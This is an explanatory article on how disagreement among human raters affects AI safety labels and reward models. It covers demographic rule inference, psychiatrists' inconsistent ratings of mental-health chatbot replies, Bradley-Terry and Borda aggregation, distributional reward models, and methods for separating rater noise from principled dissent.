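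Oesterling and colleagues also inferred rules for demographic groups from each group's majority label. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice, and the chatbot responded warmly before asking about Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call the response unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another conversation, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. College-educated raters labeled the suggestion unsafe as possible medical advice, while raters with a high school education or less labeled it safe.

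They then compared each group's rules with rules learned from the majority labels of all raters. For most groups, some rules applied to conversations that the group called unsafe but the overall majority called safe. A model trained only on the majority labels would not learn those objections. The distinctive rules explained less of the disagreement for White raters, women, Gen Z and college graduates. Oesterling and colleagues note that these are the largest groups in their categories, so the overall majority resembles them more. Group size can't be the whole explanation for ethnicity, because DICES had 30 White raters and 29 Black raters.

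The method has no direct way to represent a minority who accept something most raters condemn, because its rules can only make a conversation unsafe. Oesterling and colleagues propose adding the distinctive rules of underrepresented groups to the majority's rules. This would catch more objections, but it would also block replies that only one group's rules flag, even if many other people find them useful. The researchers make no causal claim about demographics and warn against using group rules to predict what an individual thinks. The inferred rules show which conversations divide people, but not whether the division comes from values, experience or different estimates of risk.

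### Three psychiatrists and 360 chatbot responses

Crowd raters may disagree because they lack relevant knowledge. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked whether qualified specialists would agree more. They wrote prompts about mental health problems, ranging from mild to severe and from indirect to explicit, and collected 360 responses from four AI models. Three certified psychiatrists discussed the scales, rated practice examples and talked through their differences in a 90-minute calibration session. Each then rated all 360 responses independently, without knowing which model had written them.

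The psychiatrists gave 8,640 ratings in total, scoring eight factors from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). The table gives each psychiatrist's mean score, the single-rater ICC for absolute agreement, and Krippendorff's alpha.

| Factor | A | B | C | ICC | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.087 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 0.161 | −0.014 |
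| Severity of harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.186 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 | 0.204 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.204 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 | 0.256 | 0.062 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 | 0.274 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.295 | 0.209 |

All the single-rater ICCs are poor on Cicchetti's bands. The ICCs for the average of all three psychiatrists range from 0.223 to 0.556, so they reach "fair" at best. The low values may partly reflect a lack of variety in the responses, which reduces an ICC. Most of the mean harm scores are above 4, which suggests that the psychiatrists found few responses dangerous.

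Jafari and colleagues measured disagreement about each type of response as the average distance of the three scores from their mean. Scores of 4, 4 and 5 give a distance of 0.44, and scores of 3, 4 and 5 give 0.67. The average was 0.598 for responses about suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The researchers suggest that psychiatrists tolerate different amounts of risk and disagree about how directive a chatbot should be in a crisis.

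The paper's summary overstates this result. It puts suicide and self-harm above every other category, but responses that might reinforce hallucinations had a slightly higher value of 0.602. The gap between suicide and ADHD is 0.137 points on a five-point scale, with a 95% interval from 0.024 to 0.256. ADHD had the lowest value of the ten categories and suicide the second highest. If the researchers chose that pair after seeing the results, the p-value of 0.022 makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

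After the ratings, each psychiatrist gave a 45- to 60-minute interview. Psychiatrist A looked first for anything that could hurt the user and was fairly satisfied if a response avoided that. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold response would make someone close the chat. Psychiatrist C emphasized culture and social circumstances. A chatbot cannot determine how isolated its user is or whom the user can consult, so C wanted it to state its limits explicitly.

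Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects three legitimate clinical outlooks and that averaging the scores produces a standard that matches none of them. They doubt that more calibration would help, because either a rater would have to abandon a considered position, or the group would drift toward a shared one and the scores would no longer measure independent judgment.

### What the negative alpha means

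The disagreement was greatest on boundaries, which covers how clearly a response states the chatbot's limits and recommends professional help. C scored 332 of the 360 responses (92%) a 2. Jafari and colleagues interpret the alpha of −0.203 as a sign that when one psychiatrist scored a response high, the others systematically scored it low. If that means the psychiatrists ranked the responses in opposite orders, the published figures don't support it.

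Alpha counts a constant gap between raters as disagreement, so it can fall below zero even if their rankings are identical. Suppose one rater scores four responses 3, 4, 4 and 5, and a stricter rater scores them 1, 2, 2 and 3. They rank the responses in exactly the same order, always two points apart. With squared differences:

- the observed disagreement is 2² = 4
- the expected disagreement, averaged over all 28 pairs of the eight scores, is 3.43
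- alpha is 1 − 4/3.43 = −0.17

The version of alpha for ordered scales gives −0.22 for the same scores, and the version for unrelated categories gives −0.12.

The ICC is a more direct test. Its numerator is the average covariance between pairs of raters, which is positive if their scores tend to rise and fall together and negative if they tend to move in opposite directions. For boundaries, the ICC is 0.087 (95% interval 0.051 to 0.123), so the psychiatrists' rankings agreed weakly on average. One pair's scores might still have tended to move in opposite directions, which anyone could check by correlating each pair's scores in the released ratings.

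C's scores also varied too little to form an opposite ranking. C gave a 2 to 163 (96%) of the 170 responses that A scored 4 and to 169 (89%) of the other 190, so C's 2s were nearly as common whatever score A gave. Since C's mean was 2.128, the remaining 28 responses must have averaged about 3.6. This fits C's statement in the interview that a response got a high grade only if the chatbot explicitly reminded users that it was an AI and not a professional, which few responses did.

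The evidence therefore points mainly to a large gap in strictness, but C scored low because C thought nearly all the responses lacked an adequate disclaimer. Subtracting each psychiatrist's mean from their scores would remove the gap and raise agreement. It would also remove C's objection, because an objection to nearly every response looks the same in the scores as a habit of scoring low.

Suppose instead that the label came from a majority vote, with a response passing if at least two of the three psychiatrists gave it 3 or more. A's scores for boundaries were all between 3 and 5, so A would pass every response, while C would fail at least the 332 responses that C scored 2. B alone would decide whether those 332 passed, although the published label would appear to come from a panel of three.

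The wording of the scale may also have contributed to the disagreement. A response scores 2 if it has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. To score 4, it must clearly state the chatbot's role and recommend professional care where needed. A response that recommends a doctor, makes no diagnosis and never mentions being an AI fits neither description. Rater A accepted such responses and rater C did not. Asking separately whether the chatbot identified itself as an AI and whether it referred the user to a professional would probably produce more consistent answers. The psychiatrists could still disagree about how much a missing disclaimer matters, but the evaluator would know that this was the dispute.

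C's harm scores were the highest of the three psychiatrists', and a 5 on this scale means no foreseeable harm, so C rated the responses as the least harmful. Jafari and colleagues instead take the high scores to mean that C saw the responses as both more harmful and less adequate. Unless C read the scale backwards, C was strict about disclaimers and empathy and lenient about harm. The labels "consistently higher" for A and "consistently lower" for C don't hold for these two factors either.

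Three raters are enough to refute the assumption that qualified, calibrated experts will always produce similar scores. Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof and ask for replication with other panels. Their overall ICC of 0.269 has a narrow interval (0.245 to 0.293) because the study included many responses, but that doesn't show how closely three other psychiatrists would have agreed.

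The study also can't establish how common each outlook is, or whether the outlooks caused the scores. Only one psychiatrist represented each outlook, and the three also differed in specialty and had between 4 and 13 years of experience. The researchers interviewed them after the ratings to explain the statistical patterns. Each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so we don't know how consistent their own ratings would be a month later.

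## Preference data and the single reward score

Developers who train chatbots often ask raters which of two replies is better instead of asking them to score each one. Differences in strictness then matter less, because even a rater as strict as psychiatrist C can say which reply is better. But training usually requires a score for each reply. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer uses the raters' comparisons to train a reward model that scores replies, then adjusts the chatbot to produce replies that score higher. When raters disagree, the reward model has to fit one set of scores to their conflicting choices.

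### From comparisons to a score

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each reply gets a score r, and the difference between two scores predicts how often raters will prefer one reply to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores predict an even split among raters. A gap of 1 predicts that 73% will prefer the higher-scoring reply, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

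Suppose a user asks how to stop taking an antidepressant. A direct answer gives a tapering schedule, and a cautious one explains the risks and tells the user to see a doctor first. If 60% of raters prefer the direct answer and 40% the cautious one, training minimizes

L = −0.6 log P − 0.4 log(1 − P)

where P is the predicted share for the direct answer. The slope of L with respect to the score gap is P − 0.6, so the minimum is at P = 0.6, and the gap is log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41.

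A reward gap of 0.41 fits two very different populations. In one, 60% of raters firmly prefer the direct answer and 40% firmly prefer the cautious one. In the other, all raters find the answers about equally good, and each picks the direct one 60% of the time. Both populations produce the same data if each rater makes one anonymous choice. If the developer asked everyone twice, raters in the first population would repeat their choice, while those in the second would do so only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

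A developer who generates both answers and shows the one with the higher score will always show the direct answer. Reinforcement learning makes the direct answer more likely but doesn't guarantee it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the ideal result, in which the trained chatbot's chance of producing a reply is proportional to its original chance times exp(βr), where r is the reply's score and β sets how hard training pushes toward high scores. If the two answers start out equally likely, the direct one has a 60% chance after training at β = 1, 88% at β = 5 and 98% at β = 10. Strong training can therefore nearly eliminate the answer that 40% of raters preferred.

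Many developers also take a majority vote on each pair before training. The 60–40 split then becomes 100–0, and widening the gap between the two scores always reduces the loss a little more. The gap therefore keeps growing until training stops or a penalty on large scores halts it.

### Pooled comparisons and the Borda count

With more than two replies, the pooled score doesn't always follow the majority. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied hidden context, their term for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. They proved that when there is hidden context, Bradley-Terry training ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each reply by the share of raters who prefer it to another reply, averaged over the other replies.

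At the best fit, the slope of the loss with respect to each score is zero, so each reply's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual average win rate. Since a higher score always gives a higher predicted average, the scores must rank the replies in the same order as their actual averages.

If the example includes a flat refusal as a third reply, the 60% rank the direct answer first, the cautious one second and the refusal last. The other 40% consider the tapering schedule dangerous, so they rank the cautious answer first, the refusal second and the direct answer last.

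| | Preferred to direct | Preferred to cautious | Preferred to refusal | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Cautious | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The cautious answer now gets the highest score, about 0.31 above the direct one. The reward model therefore predicts that only 42% of raters prefer the direct answer to the cautious one, when 60% do. No three scores could match all the data. To fit both 60% figures, the direct answer would have to score 0.41 above each of the others, which would give the cautious answer and the refusal equal scores even though everyone prefers the cautious answer to the refusal. More generally, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that a single Bradley-Terry model cannot represent a mixture of different ones.

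In this case the pooled score favors the cautious answer, the minority's first choice, because nobody ranks it last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favoring broad acceptability, and report the common criticism that it can reward bland replies. If the developer first takes a majority vote on each pair, training follows the Copeland rule, which counts how many of these votes each reply wins. The direct answer wins both of its votes, so it comes first.

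The Borda result also depends on which replies the developer includes. Without the refusal, the direct answer wins. If the developer keeps the refusal and adds a wordier copy of the direct answer, which everyone ranks just below the original, the direct answer's Borda count rises to 73% and the cautious answer's falls to 60%. The order flips again, although nobody has changed how they rank the original replies. Shirali and colleagues show that the same problem affects direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains the chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. In one of their examples, raising a third reply's share of the sampled replies from 2% to 4% reverses the ranking of the other two, even with unlimited data.

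Raters who understand the rule can exploit it. If the 60% falsely claim to prefer the refusal to the cautious answer, the cautious answer's count drops from 70% to 40%, and the direct answer wins with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this incentive to misreport, which voting theorists have long known about.

Comparisons also leave out how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users don't need the information and each lose one unit of benefit from seeing it, while the other 20% each gain ten units. Including it raises the average benefit by 1.2 units (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1), but the chatbot learns to leave it out because 80% of the comparisons go against it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no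 method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. They add that giving more weight to extreme preferences has its own dangers.

Pooling is sometimes harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Bradley-Terry scores rank replies by average benefit if differences between raters act like the same random noise around every reply. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF respects pairwise majorities when a single evaluator labels each comparison. Which result applies depends on how the developer collected the data.

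### What reward models do when raters are divided

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) measured how often real raters are divided. The researchers obtained the individual ratings behind two public datasets that had previously included only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of replies with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. A pair counted as divided if raters disagreed about which reply was better, unless every rater either called it a tie or had only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs were divided. The original release of HelpSteer2 had excluded examples with high disagreement, so a developer who used it would have seen less disagreement.

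The researchers examined samples of the pairs that raters disagreed on and sorted the causes into ten types. A pair could have more than one cause.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
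| Factual or other errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |
| One reply complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both replies refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |

(The table leaves out two causes, which concern refusals on grounds of safety or limited capabilities.)

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects personal preferences, not rater error. The evidence supports this for length and format, where raters can disagree without either being wrong. It is weaker evidence that reward models erase well-founded objections, since a preference for short answers is not a safety concern. The researchers also relied on their own interpretation to identify the causes of disagreement. When three of them labeled the same 50 pairs from each dataset, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2, around the minimum Krippendorff would accept even for tentative conclusions.

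The researchers then tested whether a reward model's score gap is smaller when raters are divided. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen divided pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair on which raters agreed. Guessing gives 0.5. Standard reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, so their score gaps did not help find the divided pairs. Training on every rater's answer instead of the majority label didn't improve the result.

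LLM judges were just as decisive. On MultiPref, a judge declared a winner in 73.1% of the pairs on which raters agreed and 73.8% of those on which they disagreed. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 64.6% and 57.3%. When raters were divided between a reply that complied with a sensitive request and one that refused, the judge preferred the complying reply 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A chatbot that refuses whenever a substantial minority sees a danger would therefore lose many of these comparisons, even though some raters agreed with it.

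Zhang and colleagues recommend finding such items and removing them from general benchmarks. This would stop a benchmark from penalizing a defensible policy, but it also filters for agreement. In the example of 100 chatbot replies, it would remove the 20 contested ones, and the benchmark would no longer measure how a chatbot handles them. Reporting results on the divided items separately would avoid both problems.

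### Reward models that predict a spread

Zhang and colleagues' reward model predicts a mean and a variance for each reply instead of a single score. It treats the difference between two replies' scores as a bell curve divided into regions. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference, and anything larger is a strong preference. Training adjusts the curve until the area of each region matches the share of raters who gave that answer.

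Suppose two replies have the same mean score. If the standard deviation of the difference between their scores is 0.5, the model predicts that 68% of raters will call the pair a tie and almost nobody will have a strong preference. If the standard deviation is 3, it predicts that only 13% will call the pair a tie, while about 31% will strongly prefer one reply and another 31% will strongly prefer the other. A Bradley-Terry model would give a score gap of zero in both cases.

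The mean-and-variance model identified divided pairs better than the standard models did, with an AUROC of 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. It also predicted individual raters' choices about as accurately as the standard models did, so recording disagreement did not noticeably reduce its accuracy. Another version, which predicts how many raters will give each score from 1 to 5, reached an AUROC of 0.65 on HelpSteer2, which means that it still ranks a divided pair below an agreed one about 35% of the time.

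A simpler way to keep disagreement is to train a Bradley-Terry model on soft labels, such as 60–40, instead of majority labels. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, confirm that this narrows the gap between scores. But a Bradley-Terry model can represent disagreement only as a narrow gap, so it cannot distinguish a pair of replies that nobody feels strongly about from a pair that splits the raters into opposing camps.

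Adding a variance doesn't fully solve this. In the usual bell-curve model,

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where s is the standard deviation of a reply's score and Φ is the area under a standard bell curve to the left of a value. A gap of 0.25 with a combined standard deviation of 1 gives 60%, but so does a gap of 2.5 with a standard deviation of 10. Fang and colleagues show that multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same number leaves all the predictions unchanged. The choices between pairs therefore can't establish how large the spread is in absolute terms.

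Their solution is to collect two further labels for each reply, one for whether it clears a low bar for quality and one for whether it clears a high bar. Suppose the bars are at 0 and 1, and a reply has a 70% chance of clearing the low bar and a 40% chance of clearing the high one. On a bell curve, these chances put the mean 0.52 standard deviations above the low bar and 0.25 below the high one. The bars are 1 apart, so the standard deviation is 1 / (0.52 + 0.25), or about 1.3, and the mean is about 0.67.

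Fang and colleagues trained models on MultiPref and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of reply pairs in which the better reply is known. Bradley-Terry was 71.7% accurate with soft labels and 75.9% with majority labels. The bell-curve model was 73.2% accurate without the extra labels and between 78.4% and 82.1% with them. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, the soft-label model scored 59.3%, slightly higher than one version with the extra labels, which scored 58.2%.

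Neither test shows that the model represents minorities better, because RewardBench counts only one reply in each pair as right. The extra labels also don't directly measure how much people disagree, because they came from another reward model or an LLM judge. It gave each reply a single score, which the researchers compared with both thresholds. The spread would be easier to interpret as disagreement if human raters supplied the labels.

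A bell curve also has only one peak. If 60% of raters give a reply 5 out of 5 and 40% give it 1, the best-fitting curve peaks at 3.4, a score that nobody gave. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Diffusion Reward Models* by borrowing a technique from image generators. Their model starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a score, and repeated runs can produce a distribution of any shape. They report that the distributions have more separate peaks when human raters disagree more. In standard use, however, they average the runs into one score, so the chatbot's training doesn't reflect the separate peaks.

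A predicted spread helps only if the developer uses it in decisions. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested one way to do this on a dataset in which half the comparisons rewarded helpfulness and the other half rewarded harmlessness, with no labels to distinguish them. They then compared how reward models scored pairs of replies to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. A standard reward model scored the harmful reply higher in 25.1% of pairs. For a model that predicted a distribution of scores, the figure was 32.1% when they used the average of each distribution. When they used the 1st percentile instead, it fell to 13.4%, and accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%.

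Scoring by the bottom of the distribution nearly gives a veto to whoever likes a reply least. In the antidepressant example, this would protect the 40% who consider the direct answer dangerous. It would also block a useful reply that a few raters dislike for poor reasons, since the distribution doesn't record raters' reasons.

### Several acceptable answers in a Malaysian study

A comparison forces raters to pick a winner even if they would accept both replies. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed this constraint in *Hidden Consensus*. They drew topics such as religion, language and work from Malaysian online discussions, and had three AI models answer each prompt. For each of 107 prompts, three of the twenty Malaysian participants marked every answer as acceptable or not and briefly explained why.

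On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), two or more answers were each accepted by at least two of the three raters. On these prompts, a system that keeps only the most accepted answer would discard at least one other that a majority also accepted. For example, on a question about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three raters accepted an answer with practical advice. Two also accepted an answer that weighed moral principle against the risk to the person's career, which the system would discard.

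The sample is small, and a "majority" here is only two people. Requiring unanimity lowers the share of prompts with more than one accepted answer from 79% to 21.5%. The 79% is also largely a result of how often participants accepted answers, which they did in 625 of 963 ratings (65%). If every rating were an independent draw with a 65% chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would have two or more answers with majority support. The 79% therefore doesn't show that the raters were applying distinct cultural perspectives, which is what Chua and colleagues suggest. The written explanations are better evidence for that, but the paper presents only a few as illustrations.

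Chua and colleagues also report that picking a single winner for each prompt makes the first answer look dominant, with 57 wins against 36 and 14 for the other two, although the second answer was accepted more often overall. But 44 prompts had no unique winner, so this lead may depend on how the researchers broke ties. They did not train a reward model, and one might give two acceptable answers nearly equal scores. The second answer would then disappear only if the chatbot always chose the answer with the higher score.

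The study's most useful contribution is its question format, which records information that a forced choice would have hidden. Guerdan and colleagues' response sets record the same kind of information for safety labels. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises the separate issue of whether the choices reflect stable preferences.

### Any single answer needs a rule

One reply to these criticisms comes from social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into a decision. If a chatbot gives everyone the same answer, some rule has to settle disagreements, and every rule has drawbacks. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) concedes that Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which concerns rankings of separate options, does not transfer directly to reward models, but maintains that no way of combining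 different preferences is neutral between values.

The three replies about antidepressants show how much the rule matters.

| Rule | Result | What the rule preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Cautious | If everyone prefers one reply to another, it ranks higher |
| Copeland | Direct | A reply that beats every other by majority wins |
| Maximal lottery | Direct | The same, and it mixes replies if majorities form a cycle |
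| Random dictatorship | Direct 60% of the time, cautious 40% | No rater gains by misreporting |
| Average benefit | Depends on how much each side cares | Strength of preference counts |

The direct answer loses under the Borda count even though 60% of raters rank it first. This violates what *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) calls majority consistency. Copeland satisfies that requirement, but the other 40% of raters have no influence on the result.

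A maximal lottery picks the mixture of replies that no other mixture beats on average. When majorities form a cycle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, the lottery spreads its choice over all three. Halpern and colleagues report that, among methods that use only anonymous comparisons, it has the smallest worst-case loss of average benefit, assuming that each rater's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model. Nash learning from human feedback, a newer training method, is designed to produce this lottery. But in the example, the direct answer beats both other replies, so the lottery always picks it, and the minority does no better than under Copeland.

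Random dictatorship draws one rater at random and follows that person's preferences. It is the main example in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) of a rule that gives raters no reason to lie about their preferences. It also gives the 40% a proportional chance of having their preferences followed. This is an odd kind of fairness for medical advice, since chance would decide which users get the tapering schedule.

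Shirali and colleagues favor average benefit, arguing that other weightings would count some people more than others. To learn it, a developer needs to know something about who made each comparison. Shirali and colleagues show that even a second comparison from the same rater allows an approximate correction to DPO. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) argues for ternary preferences, in which raters compare three replies instead of two.

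More information about raters doesn't always let the developer use more of the data. Shirali and colleagues studied the case where every type of user has judged every pair. They found a DPO-style training loss that leads to the best average result given enough data, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. They also proved that no such loss can use the rest, so in this case a developer who wants to serve every type of user with a single directly trained chatbot has to drop the contested pairs. Training a separate reward model for each type avoids the problem but takes more resources.

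A rule's guarantees may also fail when a real reward model applies it. The Borda result assumes that each reply can have any score, but a real model computes all its scores from shared parameters. Ge and colleagues showed in 2024 that a simple linear model can rank one reply above another even when every voter prefers the second. This happens because training favors parameters that produce wide score gaps on the most common or most pronounced kinds of comparison, and those parameters can reverse a small difference on which everyone agrees.

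Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, found that more flexible models, including small neural networks, can fail in the same way. They ruled out this failure for linear models under idealized conditions, with comparisons spread evenly over all the ways replies can differ. Even then, the scores could contradict a consistent set of majority preferences. These proofs show that failures can happen in constructed cases, but they don't establish how often real reward models overrule a unanimous preference.

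A developer can avoid some of these choices by allowing more than one answer. Halpern and colleagues describe training a small set of reward models whose combined choices reproduce the observed split, so that 60% of the weight would favor the direct answer and 40% the cautious one. The chatbot could then show both answers or pick the one that matches the user's stated preference. A developer could go further and learn a reward for each user, though Halpern and colleagues warn that this may reinforce what people already believe. Shirali and colleagues accept that a single policy may be better where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences. For example, whether two weeks is long enough to come off a particular antidepressant is partly a medical question, and personalizing the answer would not make a dangerous schedule safe.

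## Telling error from principled disagreement

A serious objection to keeping every rating is that some dissenting ratings are not opinions. Raters click the wrong button, misread a reply, or guess because the instructions are vague. Suppose ten raters agree that a set of replies is harmless, but each clicks the wrong button 3% of the time. About 26% of the replies will still receive at least one dissenting rating (1 − 0.97¹⁰). A developer who treated every dissent as a warning would review about a quarter of the replies unnecessarily.

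An evaluator therefore needs a testable definition of legitimate disagreement. One workable definition requires that the rater give the same answer when asked again, have a relevant reason, answer similar items similarly, and still disagree once the instructions are clear. None of these checks is enough alone, because most bad ratings can pass at least one.

| Why the rater disagrees | Same answer again | Relevant reason | Pattern across items | Survives clearer instructions |
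|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks at random | No | No | No | Yes |
| Misunderstood the task | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Has no settled view | Often not | Sometimes | Weak | Varies |
| Thinks two weeks is too short to come off the drug | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Asking the same person again

*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses repeated ratings to estimate how much disagreement about whether comments are toxic is noise. Its main dataset has 1.8 million online comments, and raters sometimes saw the same comment more than once, producing 100,696 repeated ratings.

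They wanted to recover each rater's primary label, the answer that person would give most often if they could rate the comment many times without remembering. Let p be the chance that a single rating differs from the primary label. On a yes-or-no question, two ratings by the same person differ when exactly one of them is off, so the rate of self-disagreement is

r = 2p(1 − p), which gives p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

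For comments that 55–60% of raters called toxic, r was 0.291, which gives a p of about 0.176. Even on these divisive comments, people repeated their own answer 71% of the time, compared with about half the time if everyone had been tossing a coin.

We can then correct the split for this noise. If a share q of raters have "toxic" as their primary label, the share who record "toxic" is q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p. For a comment with six "toxic" ratings out of ten, q is (0.6 − 0.176) / (1 − 0.352) = 0.65. The correction moves the split from 60–40 to about 65–35, so most of the disagreement remains.

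But the formula can erase a small minority. If one rater in ten objects and p is 0.12, it gives a negative share of objectors, which Gordon and colleagues set to zero. The result is then the same as a majority vote.

They then scored classifiers against individual primary labels instead of one gold label per comment. In the paper's summary, they describe performance on the toxicity task as corrected from 0.95 to 0.73 ROC AUC (also called AUROC, which here measures how well a classifier ranks toxic comments above harmless ones). The 0.95 is the best published classifier's score, whereas the 0.73 belongs to a hypothetical classifier that always predicts the majority's answer. But a real classifier that Gordon and colleagues tested fell by about as much, from 0.973 to 0.726.

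The score drops because every rater now counts, not because noise was removed. The imaginary classifier scores 1.00 against gold labels, 0.697 against all the raw ratings, and 0.734 once the estimated noise is gone, so removing noise recovers a little of the loss. The same thing happens with the 100 chatbot replies. A filter that flags exactly the 30 replies the majority calls unsafe has a ROC AUC of 1.00 against the gold labels. Against the 1,000 individual ratings, it catches 300 of the 360 "unsafe" ratings with no false alarms, and its ROC AUC is 0.92, although no rater made a mistake.

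Gordon and colleagues repeated the exercise on four other tasks. The table shows the accuracy of a classifier that always predicts the majority's answer, which would score 100% against gold labels.

| Task | All raw ratings | Estimated noise removed |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility of articles | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Meaning of an ambiguous word | 98.7% | 99.7% |
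| Objects in photographs | 90.1% | 91.1% |

Almost none of the disagreement about adult content looks like noise, compared with more than a quarter of the disagreement about credibility. The credibility estimate is weaker because nobody had rated the same article twice. Gordon and colleagues instead used a model that predicts each rater's answers from those of similar raters, as film recommendation systems do, and counted its errors as noise. This method treats a firm opinion that only one person holds as noise. For the adult-content data, which allowed both estimates, the noise rate was 5.4% from repeated ratings but 22.6% from the prediction model. An evaluator who wants to protect minority judgments should therefore collect some repeated ratings.

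Gordon and colleagues also checked the method on 2,662 cases in which one person had rated the same comment at least three times. The method brought the measured accuracy 27% closer to the figure based on each person's most frequent answer. Repetition catches only slips, because a rater who believes that every reply about changing a prescription is unsafe will rate such replies unsafe each time.

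### Raters with no settled view

A rater may also change their answer because they never had an opinion. Survey researchers have known this since 1964, when Philip Converse reported that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political questions months apart. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that AI developers should check whether raters have an opinion before deciding how to combine their ratings. The argument applies equally to developers who want to preserve minority views, since a minority rating may not reflect a view.

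The first piece of evidence comes from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. When the same person scored two nearly identical exchanges, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 cases (20%). One person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted 44 cases in which a rater had rated identical content inconsistently by likely cause. They attributed 25 to the rater having no preference and 14 to the rater constructing a preference on the spot. For example, one rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

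These proportions describe only ratings already known to be inconsistent. The researchers also classified them partly by content, so an erratic score for a greeting counted as "no preference" almost by definition. A rater with no preference about greetings may still have a firm opinion about a topic such as antidepressants.

The PluriHarms results matter more for safety. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, a rater's scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

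Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority harm label for 18.6% of the prompts. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, so their inconsistency made the combined labels more lenient instead of canceling out. Part of the link between inconsistency and lower scores may come from the scale, because a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters would produce better reward models.

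This filter has one advantage over the agreement filters described earlier because it compares raters with themselves, so the three strict raters who called all 20 contested replies unsafe would pass it. But it should not be applied too rigidly. Someone who sees merit on both sides and picks the same reply 75% of the time has a weak preference, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on it can be defensible.

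### Asking for reasons

When raters explain their labels, other people can check their reasoning. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) used explanations to separate mistakes from defensible differences in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it, or neither. Four raters labeled 500 items and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, 1,933 in all. At least a month later, each rater judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense, without seeing who had written it. A label counted as an error if none of the raters who gave it still accepted their own explanation.

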